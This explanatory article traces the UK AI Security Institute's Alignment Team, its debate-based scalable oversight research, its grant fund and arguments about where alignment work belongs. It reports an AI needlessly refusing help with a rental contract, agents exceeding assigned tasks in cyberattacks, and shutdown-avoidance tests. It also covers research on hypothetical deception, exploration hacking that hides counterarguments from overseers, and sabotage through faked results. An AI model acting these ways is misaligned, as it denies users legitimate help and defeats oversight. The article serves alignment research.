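# The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team and Its Grants: Training Researchers in AI Oversight

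## Scalable oversight and its path from OpenAI to a British government institute

The Alignment Team is a research group in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The team works on alignment, which means training AI systems to reliably do what people want and not pursue harmful actions of their own. It formed in 2025 under Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who had led safety teams at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Its members do their own research and also pay outside researchers through the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025. In June 2026, Irving and several colleagues left to found a non-profit, now called Resolution.

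The team first researched a problem called scalable oversight and a proposed solution called debate, both of which predate the institute.

### Judging what one cannot check

AI systems learn partly from people's judgements. A person rates what the system did, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the person can tell good behaviour from bad. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday and it answers "Alaska". The person knows their own tastes but little about the hundreds of other places they might go, so they can't tell whether there is a much better answer. If they reward this one because it sounds right, they teach the assistant to give plausible answers rather than the best ones.

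Scalable oversight is the search for methods that close this gap. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* defines it as the question of how people can correctly reward behaviour they cannot efficiently judge. "Scalable" refers to the hope that supervision will keep up as systems become more capable than their supervisors.

The holiday example comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), which Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote at OpenAI. They arranged tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, for the system to imitate. Other tasks, such as making a robot with unfamiliar controls do a backflip, are beyond the person's skill but easy to judge by eye. Answers are harder still to supervise when their flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the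 flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed and need criticism in turn. Irving and colleagues proposed continuing this chain of criticism as a contest.

In its simplest form, the contest has two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater only for winning. The system improves by playing against itself repeatedly, as earlier programs did to learn Go.

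On the holiday question, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten her original answer. The judge sees only one line of argument out of an enormous tree of possible ones, but Irving and colleagues claimed that if both debaters are strong, this line is evidence about the whole tree. They compared this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a champion's move but can count the score at the end of a game between two champions.

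All of this depends on what they called their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hoped three other things would also be true. First, at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Second, ordinary training methods would be able to find something close to that equilibrium. Third, the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate. Because human time is costly, a second model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge most of the time.

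Support for these hopes was modest in 2018. Irving and colleagues offered a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits and an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect debaters lead a limited judge to answers far beyond what the judge could check alone.

Debate is a form of prosaic alignment, which is work on aligning AI built with present machine-learning methods, without assuming a new theory of intelligence. If more data and computing power are enough to take these methods to human level or beyond, alignment researchers already know roughly what they will have to align and have no good reason to wait. Some researchers doubt that anyone can align such systems without first understanding intelligence much better. Debate more or less assumes that this understanding isn't needed, since it leaves the design of the neural network alone and changes only what training rewards.

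### OpenAI's Reflection Team and the human judge

Irving worked in other fields before AI safety. According to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, he earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, worked on computational physics and geometry for employers that included the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital (he has screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *Up*), and co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team.

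*Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a set of slides for a talk that April, describes the Reflection team as one of four in the company's safety division. Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks, Robustness dealt with failures that occur even when the training objective is right, and Foresight studied how networks improve with size. Reflection's job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to arrive at answers they would still endorse after thinking it over. Irving expected direct human feedback to fail once systems passed human level, so he proposed that AI systems help supervise AI systems. He listed debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as three closely related ways to do that. In amplification, a person checks an answer by asking the system smaller questions and comparing the replies. Recursive reward modelling came from DeepMind,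 which was also working on the problem by 2019.

Irving saw the judge as debate's weak point. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), he and Amanda Askell, his colleague at OpenAI, argued that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias may reach better answers than they could have alone. But a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed may reward the debater that flatters it, which makes malicious debate the best strategy. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. In his slides, Irving called the threshold's existence mostly an educated guess, though one that Christiano shared, and added that people seem to be near the threshold.

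Experiments could test the guess, but the language models of 2019 were too weak to hold a debate worth judging. Irving and Askell therefore proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge, on realistic questions that involve values. What the researchers learned about judging could later carry over to machines. Most machine-learning researchers lack the skill to design careful experiments on human subjects, so the two asked psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and others to join in. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the company's announcement of the paper, promised to hire social scientists full time and reported a first workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

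The slides also describe a second worry, about the debaters. Alice says there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one if there were any, and he hasn't. Whether his failure is evidence depends on how good he is at finding swans, which the judge has no way of knowing. Irving considered five possible fixes, found a drawback in most of them, and left the last line of the list as an open question. In a closely related difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. That problem was still an obstacle when the Alignment Team started work six years later.

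### Three authors, three directions

Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Irving, who wrote the debate paper, all left OpenAI. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Christiano had come to OpenAI after a doctorate in learning theory and eventually ran its language model alignment team. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a separate research organisation. He later worked on AI safety and standards in government, and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Irving went to DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team.

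*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022), a recruitment post from May 2022, describes that team's programme. DeepMind had divided the work between two groups. The Alignment Team tried out many ideas on a small scale, and Irving's group applied the most promising ones to the company's largest language models. By then the idea of debate had become looser. Shah and Irving wrote that it should be understood as AI agents criticising themselves, and that they expected the final method to differ a good deal from the two-player game. They wanted to combine it with ways of checking that a model's stated reasons are its real ones, and with deliberate attempts to provoke failures. They were also hiring cognitive scientists to run experiments on people, in line with the 2019 appeal to social scientists.

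So the 2018 game changed in the first move, but the question behind it remained, as did the conviction that the human judge needs to be studied as much as the machine.

### A government body with a technical staff

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants. An advertisement for an operations post on the Alignment Team offers a salary of £54,415 and a departmental contribution of £15,764 to a civil service pension. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* gives the institute's purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and calls it the largest government team in the world devoted to AI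 safety and security research.

Most ministries do not employ people like these. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that the Malaysian paper carried, describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His group attacks AI models to find weaknesses before criminals do, and shares its findings with the companies. The group needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. To hire at this level, the institute pays outside the ordinary civil service scale for digital staff. AISI's *Research Manager* (2025), an advertisement for an Alignment Team post, offered £105,000 to £115,000 at its lowest grade, made up of a £55,805 base salary and a special allowance for technical talent.

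Irving left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and started work in April 2024. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself and too few senior technical people were helping governments to coordinate. Two years later, as he prepared to leave the institute, he recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he had thought of the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. Nobody seems to have planned in 2023 for his move to bring scalable oversight to the British government.

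In April 2024, the institute's technical work consisted mostly of evaluations, which test what dangerous things a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Before he accepted the job, Irving asked what he would work on if others already had evaluations covered. When someone asked him what he thought, he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. By the time he described this, he was spending most of his working hours on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it and they cannot stop it.

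### The Safety Case Team and its successors

Shortly after Irving's arrival, the institute set up a Safety Case Team. According to the institute's recruitment notice, which the job site Jobijoba reposted, the team's researchers would work on safety cases with AI laboratories and academics. They would also assemble teams and organise workshops so that others could do such work.

As Irving tells it, the institute split the team into several because risks that exist today call for different work from risks that may never appear. Where developers agree on a threat and have defences in place, as with the safeguards that stop people from using a chatbot to make biological weapons, government researchers can concentrate on breaking those defences. Developers agreed much less about loss of control. When the institute took up AI control, the study of measures that hold even if a model is actively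 trying to get round them, no developer had such measures running, so the researchers had to simulate the defence before they could attack it. Alignment, which Irving called "subtler still", aims to train a model that does not try to get round such measures in the first place.

The institute wanted alignment research as well as control because control depends in part on people auditing what the AI system does. AISI judged that beyond some level of capability, auditors could no longer cope without further scientific progress. Past that point, the system itself must be trained to be trustworthy. The holiday problem arises here too, because a person who cannot audit a system's behaviour also cannot reward it correctly.

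Irving does not say which teams came directly out of the split. By May 2025 the institute had a Solutions Group with three teams, for safeguards, control and alignment, and it called the alignment team new in an advertisement for a research manager. Jacob Pfau, one of its researchers, had also called the team new a month earlier in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025). On 6 May the institute released a research agenda that included alignment and control among the technical solutions it would pursue. techUK (2025), the trade association of the British technology industry, summarised the agenda for its members. The next day Hilton (2025) opened a series of posts on the team's plans with *UK AISI Alignment Team*. The team's first aim was to use scalable oversight to train honest AI systems, and it would work through debate as the example.

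Pfau said the team would write safety case sketches, which outline a safety argument and mark the missing evidence as open problems, and would fund people to solve those problems. The funding is new in this history, since Irving's groups at OpenAI and DeepMind had grown by hiring. The new team meant to hire too, and its research manager's duties included finding complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists and getting them excited about the job. The manager would also recommend outside projects to fund, and supervise them.

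### Where the members came from

Benjamin Hilton became head of the team. His own profile, *Benjamin Hilton*, lists earlier posts at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, the Department for International Trade, Imperial College London and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with high social impact. He did research and writing there, and according to its *Author archive* he has master's degrees in economics and theoretical physics. Before the team launched, he had posted a sketch of a safety case for AI control.

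Pfau joined the institute while working on a doctorate at New York University, and he continued the degree afterwards. NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* names his supervisors as Sam Bowman and He He, and gives his subject as the ways in which language models fail to generalise honestly. He had previously studied mathematics, computer science and philosophy in three countries. His résumé, *Jacob Pfau*, includes a master's dissertation on bluffing in games of perfect information, which was reasonable preparation for the theory of debate. *Jacob Pfau* from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes him as both a research scientist at the institute and a student at NYU.

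Marie Buhl, a research scientist on the team, came from policy research. GovAI's *Marie Buhl* describes her work at the Centre for the Governance of AI on how regulators could use safety cases. Before that, she worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Rethink Priorities, according to IAPS's *Marie Buhl*. Her degree is in philosophy, politics and economics.

Alex Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, the team's grant fund. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* credits him with an automated headhunting tool at 80,000 Hours that placed more than 50 people in AI safety and governance jobs, and with co-founding the organisations LASR and Leaf. So his speciality was bringing new people into the field. He is now a co-founder of Resolution.

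Of these five people, only Irving is documented as having worked at an AI company. The others came from the civil service, universities and non-profits, though Pfau is the least certain case, since doctoral students in machine learning often spend a summer in industry. Irving, a senior researcher, left OpenAI and DeepMind at different times, and the government's team formed around him rather than moving over from either company.

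The authorship of the team's first publications also suggests this. Hilton's series lists six posts from the spring and early summer of 2025. Irving is an author of all six, Pfau of three, and Hilton and Buhl of two each. The only post that presents a new form of debate is by Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led that work and was at Google DeepMind at the time. So when Irving moved, part of this line of research stayed at a company, and the government team depended on that part for its main theoretical idea.

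Two of the six posts return to problems discussed in 2019. Irving wrote one alone, on systematic errors by human judges, the subject of his 2019 paper with Askell. *The need to relativise in debate*, written with Simon Marshall, takes up a warning from the 2019 slides that theorists of debate should avoid certain powerful proofs, because these rewrite a question in algebra that would not be natural for any trained system.

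Other parts of the team's approach did not come from OpenAI. Buhl had worked on safety cases as a regulatory tool, Hilton knew how the British government works, and Holness-Tofts had spent years matching people to jobs in AI safety. A company's safety team has little use for most of this experience, but it is almost essential to a government team that wants to divide a problem into parts and pay outsiders to solve them. This experience also made the Alignment Team more than a copy of the Reflection Team. But only Irving had long experience of debate, and he was not giving it his full attention. By his own estimate, alignment and other narrow topics took up about 80 per cent of his technical advising when he arrived, in the form of safety cases, and about 20 per cent by the end, with the rest spread across most of the institute's research teams.

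The questions, methods and people behind this research had now moved to a new employer twice. To survive such a move, a line of research needs at least someone who remembers why the earlier attempts failed, problems stated clearly enough for a stranger to start on them, and a funder who will wait years for a result. It also needs newcomers who learn the subject well enough to carry on after the founder has gone, and training them takes the longest. In the spring of 2025 the institute had Irving, the beginnings of a list of problems, a government willing to pay, and about a year to find the rest.

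## Where this research should be done: government, companies or independent non-profits

When Irving left DeepMind at the end of 2023, he believed that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged at an AI company, which has the newest models and can run experiments at full scale. Two years into his government job, he called this view "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders".

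He still thought that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or complete access to the internals of the best models. But people who do this work every day can easily come to think it is the only work that matters. He wrote that this, along with shared tastes and some groupthink, leads company safety teams to try a fairly narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough.

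Many researchers still hold the view he gave up, and they have good reasons.

### What a company can offer

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) argues that companies like OpenAI are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires frontier models, the most capable of the day, and a great deal of computing power. It also argues that safety work should be closely tied to building and releasing models, because gradual release reveals problems early and gives concrete evidence of what works.

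Research done inside a company can also reach deployed systems more directly. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a company's safety team reasons that technical safety work matters only if it influences an important deployed system. Someone outside the company has to hope that the right employee reads the paper, finds it convincing and changes course. Inside the company, making that case is a manager's job. If very capable AI is only a few years away, influencing companies from outside may take too long. One reader of the post added that companies' equipment lets staff run more small experiments as well as bigger ones. The same reader had seen teams at Microsoft with less computing power than a student could rent. Another reader thought people join these companies mainly for money and status, and wished they would admit it.

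These advantages have produced some results at Anthropic. Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) how the company tests its Claude models. One AI model puts the model being tested into a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a separate model judges the tested model's response. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's September and November 2025 models each clearly improved on their predecessors. The company also added some training examples and prompts to stop models from taking harmful actions on their own initiative during a task, and the rate of such actions in its tests fell to almost zero. No outside group could have done this, because it required changing how Anthropic trains its products.

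Leike does not claim that these methods will last. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, so in his words researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode". Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard tasks with no clear right answer, but it made little progress and does not really know why. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document by another Anthropic researcher, also describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Both researchers are more confident about present models than about future ones, which are the main target of scalable oversight.

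Critics of company research usually say it leaves researchers little freedom. The researcher about to join a company expected most newcomers to speed up an existing programme rather than start one, and thought that most of the promising programmes had begun elsewhere. AI control, for example, came from the non-profit Redwood Research. One exception is the discovery of the obfuscated arguments problem, which matters a good deal to debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem came to light at OpenAI, in human experiments run by Beth Barnes, whom he had hired.

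Some critics object to working for AI companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and will use any safety result to make AI more powerful if they can. Irving had felt this concern at DeepMind. He thought that in many cases the benefits to safety outweighed the risk of speeding up AI, but he found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day" and was relieved to stop relying on them.

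### Irving and Amodei on generalisation

The need for research outside the companies depends partly on whether the companies' present methods will keep working. Irving recalls that he and Dario Amodei, his co-author on the debate paper, already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. As he remembers it, Amodei thought that if you train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will carry over to situations not covered in training. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere between human level and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). On his view, all the available data come from before that change, so nobody can use them to predict how a model will behave when it happens.

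Part of his distrust comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After they also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

Tom Reed, a former colleague of Irving's at the institute who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones should generalise better. Irving replied that a current Claude model had just refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. He granted that generalisation may improve as models do, but did not want to rely on it. I don't think either anecdote settles much, since Sparrow is old and a needless refusal is a different kind of failure from a harmful act.

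His better example is from the game of Go, where a program that trains only against a fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. A human judge of a superhuman system could be the weak opponent. Reed pointed out that this problem should hold back a system's abilities as well as its alignment, so perhaps dangerous systems would never arrive. Irving answered that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at one stage seemed superhuman in games against itself but lost badly to a human player, and its developers then found and fixed the fault. Even if mistakes in training for ability and for alignment were equally common, developers could learn by trial and error only from the first kind, which produces a weak model that people eventually notice. A mistake in training for alignment might produce a model that takes over before developers can try again.

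All this rests on Irving's memory of what Amodei thought, and Amodei's own writing is more guarded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls misalignment a real risk and says that training a model is more like growing something than building it. But he rejects the claim that theory shows disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. In his view, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong. One such story is that a model will pursue a single goal and therefore seek power. Anthropic's researchers found that models are messier than this, picking up a wide range of humanlike characters, or personas, from the text they first learn from. Later training seems to select among these personas.

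Both men think generalisation is hard to predict. Amodei therefore trusts theory less and wants to study real models closely, while Irving is less willing to rely on evidence from those models to answer questions about much stronger ones. They are closer than the blackboard story suggests, because Irving also has hopes for personas. If researchers understood how a model's traits are connected and could preserve that structure through training, a model's good character might last as it became superintelligent, though he thinks this needs a theory that nobody has written yet.

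They have also moved closer to agreement on when to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. When Reed asked Irving when the right time to slow down would be, he said "Now". But they would probably use the extra time differently. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Irving wants much more of the effort to go into modelling systems that do not exist yet, and doubts that the companies will do it.

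### Why a researcher might join a government

In his case for government, Irving wrote in 2024 that most people at AI companies mean well but are under constant market pressure to put speed before caution. He argued that governments can help rival companies agree on a safer course, but that they need to know how much is still uncertain to do so. Irving thought every existing technical approach to safety had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it with confidence, and he saw great value in making this public.

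After leaving, he named three things he had at the institute but not at OpenAI or DeepMind. He was close to national security staff, who hold some of the information needed for a good account of the risks. He was close to policy, and within days of his arrival colleagues wanted his help wording the commitments for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He could also talk to other governments, which sometimes listen only to governments. The institute would present its own research together with work by METR and Apollo, two independent organisations that test AI models, and foreign officials took more notice than they would have if METR and Apollo had come alone.

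Irving also argues that an additional safety researcher adds less at a company than in a government or a non-profit, because companies already employ many. He told 80,000 Hours that many company researchers should therefore leave and join governments, though it would probably be bad if all of them did. He thinks researchers who object that nobody else is pursuing their particular idea are judging their impact too narrowly, because they could advise a government on a broad range of questions and the company would partly make up for their absence.

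The researcher who was about to join a company gave this argument some support, conceding that far more people want these jobs than the companies can hire and that the next candidate might be nearly as good. But the argument works only if the government has suitable work for the person who moves, and Irving's examples are mostly of testing models and advising officials. They don't show that a government department is a good place to prove theorems about debate, which requires no secret intelligence and produces work that few ministers will read.

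Government's ability to bring funders together is a better argument for doing alignment research there. AISI's Alignment Project has the backing of the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. It is hard to imagine one AI company persuading its competitors to pay into its research fund. OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million, said AISI was well placed to direct the money because it had already assembled this coalition, had experience of running research funds, and had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. The fund totalled £27 million by the time AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards.

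Funding from developers somewhat limits the government's independence from them. OpenAI's share is about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund. The company says its grant does not influence how the institute chooses projects. That is the right arrangement, but the fund still relies on companies continuing to give.

As he prepared to leave, Irving wrote that some of the institute's work is good because it happens inside the British government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. I would put the grant fund mostly in the first group. The team's own research on debate mostly needs talent and independence, and a non-profit can have both.

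### Resolution's case for independence

The founders of Resolution, Irving's new non-profit, considered joining a company instead. That would have solved several problems, including security and access to models. They gave two main reasons for not joining one.

They put one reason bluntly: "We might need to yell". Their research might produce only obstacles, meaning evidence that alignment is harder than people hope, and it is easier to be loud about that from outside. Irving later said that this wording had given the wrong impression, because it made the warning sound like something for the end. He now wants Resolution to publish obstacles and partial successes throughout, and to celebrate both equally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts the argument. In his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026), he welcomed the new organisation and its freedom to raise the alarm if it thinks the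 leading companies are doing something dangerous. Anthropic risks little by such praise, but it shows that someone with a stake in one of those companies sees a need for critics who don't work there.

The other reason was that Resolution's founders believe safety research at the companies has collapsed into too few approaches, almost all of them experimental. Someone who joins on the promise of doing something different might still be drawn into urgent work on the next model. The founders admit that the same could happen at Resolution, and plan to give each research director considerable freedom over direction and hiring. OpenAI partly agrees with them. It says that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research, and wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. It also sees a need for research that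 would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

Irving thinks the companies neglect theory because machine-learning researchers have succeeded through experiments for decades. But researchers can use theory to study things that today's models are too weak to show. When two current models debate, their accuracy drops and the debate breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. Experiments on current models therefore provide little evidence about long debates between much stronger ones. Researchers can still model such a debate mathematically and examine whether the honest side wins. Irving also wants small experiments designed to reproduce obstacles that would normally appear only in stronger systems.

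His claim that the companies do hardly any theory is a little too strong for debate, since Brown-Cohen has done theoretical work on it at Google DeepMind. But Brown-Cohen is one productive theorist, not a large programme, and OpenAI's statement suggests that the companies themselves expect much of this work to happen elsewhere.

Small non-profits already had the freedom that Resolution wants, but its founders say that none of those working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies train their largest models. They think size will help, mainly because they expect different areas of research to fill each other's gaps. For example, game theory might show that debate has a safe equilibrium, but that is useless if ordinary training never reaches it, and learning theory is needed to find out whether it does. If superintelligence arrives in a few years, specialists in separate organisations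 who share ideas every six months will have very few exchanges before then. A large organisation can also spread the cost of security and of automated research, on which Resolution is relying heavily.

Resolution's independence is also limited because it will need the companies' best models for its automated research. Its founders expect that companies may refuse to share them without strong security, or may not be free to decide whether to share them. A reader who replied to Leike's article argued that automated research in general could make science worse at correcting itself. Independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but if they all rely on the same few models, they may all make the same mistakes. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which should catch some of these errors but not those that all the families share.

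Resolution's founders explain why they did not join a company, but they do not argue that government was the wrong place for them, and Irving wrote that his reasons for joining the institute still held. Their departure therefore does not imply that they reject government research.

### What universities add

OpenAI, Irving and Resolution all see a role for universities, though none wants to leave the whole problem to them. Universities offer a breadth of expertise that the work needs. The Alignment Project covers subjects from computational complexity and cryptography to economics and cognitive science, and no company or government team could hire experts in all of them. Irving thinks the world has never really put the best researchers from many fields to work on alignment. He wants them largely for help with finding good definitions. First-rate theorists are skilled at finding the right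 way to describe a problem, and he sees a fair chance that this skill would carry over quickly to a new subject.

Some academic fields also have habits that alignment research needs. In complexity theory, a few of the most celebrated results show that whole families of methods cannot settle P versus NP, which is roughly the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers in the field can become famous for proving that a promising approach must fail, and Resolution hopes to adopt this attitude.

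Universities also give people time to become good researchers. Resolution's founders say that judgement about which theorems to prove comes from long experience and intensive mentoring, and that healthy sciences have close contact between generations. Universities are built around this kind of training. A doctorate gives students unusual freedom to pursue their own questions, and the researcher weighing up a company job thought doctoral study was a uniquely good place to develop research taste. A professor with a permanent post can work on a problem for decades and pass it on to students who do the same.

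There may not be decades for this work, since Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is only two or three years away, although he hopes for ten or twenty. A doctorate started now could easily finish after that date. Irving thinks progress could be quick if the mathematics turns out to be shallow, perhaps within six months or a year for some questions, but says it would be "very rough" if the subject needed decades of deep theory. Researchers also sometimes leave permanent posts. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, had already given up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus.

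### Where the views part

Almost nobody wants all the research done in one type of organisation. OpenAI funds outsiders, Resolution says that some problems are best suited to companies and others to universities, and Irving would not want every safety researcher to work near policy. They disagree about where an extra researcher or million pounds would do the most good. That depends on five questions, and evidence can help answer all of them.

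Where alignment research should be done depends partly on whether researchers can split the problem into parts and solve them separately. If they can, a government fund can pay people in many countries who have never met. If the parts make sense only together, it is better to put the researchers in one building. Irving has backed both approaches. At the institute, he helped give problems to outside researchers. At Resolution, he expects scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of personas to make up for each other's weaknesses, which is harder to arrange through separate grants.

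Another question is whether theory and experiment advance. If theorists' results never affect a real system, that will support Amodei's scepticism about first principles. Irving's distrust of experiments will look justified if methods that work on today's models fail on stronger ones. Neither approach has achieved much so far. Leike reports little progress on hard tasks that lack clear answers, and Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work reliably with superintelligent models.

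A grant can pay for some of a professor's time, but the case for a fund depends on whether recipients keep working on alignment or go back to their old subjects when the money runs out. If they stay and bring their students with them, a fairly small sum can build up a field rather than only pay for some papers.

The field also needs places to train newcomers. Companies have excellent mentors, but they mostly guide people working on the company's existing programme. Irving recommends the institute to people early in their careers, but says it finds talented junior researchers much more easily than senior researchers who could advise them. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that this may leave those people with fewer opportunities.

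Finally, people and money have to stay long enough for the work to produce results. Companies can pay the most, but they can also change their priorities. A non-profit has to keep raising funds, and a government has to keep researchers whom companies and non-profits also want. Good working conditions are not always enough to keep a researcher. Irving called the institute his favourite job to date but left because his partner was better off in the United States.

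## Can alignment be divided into problems that outsiders can solve?

In May 2025, the Alignment Team adopted a plan that depends on dividing alignment into problems outsiders can solve. UK AISI set out the plan in the opening post of Hilton's series. The team would write a safety case sketch for a promising method, restate each gap in the argument as a problem in an established field, such as complexity theory or cognitive science, and pay specialists who had never worked on alignment to solve it.

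The sketch is meant to solve a coordination problem. Alignment needs theory to explain why a method should work, experiments to check the theory on real models, and engineering to make the method efficient, and progress on each depends on the others. Researchers who can't see the whole tend to pick whatever is elegant or easy to test, while more important problems go unattended. A shared picture of how the problems fit together would let many people work on them at once. The team thought there were already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists.

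### Honesty and asymptotic guarantees

The team began with honesty because it thought many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm, or have it work on other alignment problems without fearing that it would sabotage the work. Honesty is also easier to define than most of what people want from AI, and in some cases people can check whether an answer is true.

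*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as honest if it gives correct answers. That is stricter than the everyday meaning, since an honest person can be wrong. The paper lists finding a better definition as an open problem, because the team hoped that one closer to the everyday meaning would need weaker assumptions.

The team also set itself apart by aiming for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. For debate, the specification might be that the system answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases. Pfau described this as a middle ground between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every situation in advance, and proving that a particular network never misbehaves, which is probably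 too hard.

The guarantee does not establish that a particular training run had enough of what the proof requires, so researchers need separate evidence that the run got close to the result in the proof. In May 2025 the team said it was far from a safety case of this kind. The theory at the time predicted that debate would fail to produce honest systems because of the obfuscated arguments problem.

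### The four claims of the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a system slightly more capable than people to do AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do what would take a person one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. The company has trained the system through debate, and its argument for safety rests on four claims.

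**The system has learned to play the game well.** Training should have brought the debaters close to equilibrium. The company would need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can get there, along with signs that further training brings little improvement. But improvement can also stall because of exploration hacking, in which a debater never uses a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it. Training can reward only what the debater tries, so progress stops just as it would at a true equilibrium. To rule this out, the company needs evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. They did not know how to get one. They also acknowledged that their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle was mostly a hunch, and they left the box for supporting evidence blank.

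**The game rewards correct answers.** Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary procedure that would follow every possible argument and counterargument to its end and ask a simulated human judge about each one. The company has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure. Debate won't do so if a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. The company also has to show that the procedure's own answers are mostly true. They might not be, because experienced researchers know some things they can't defend step by step, a debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and the judges may share a bias. Trial debates in mathematics could measure judges' errors against known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known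 answers. Finally, small changes in the inputs must not overturn the result. The evidence box for this condition, called stability, is also blank.

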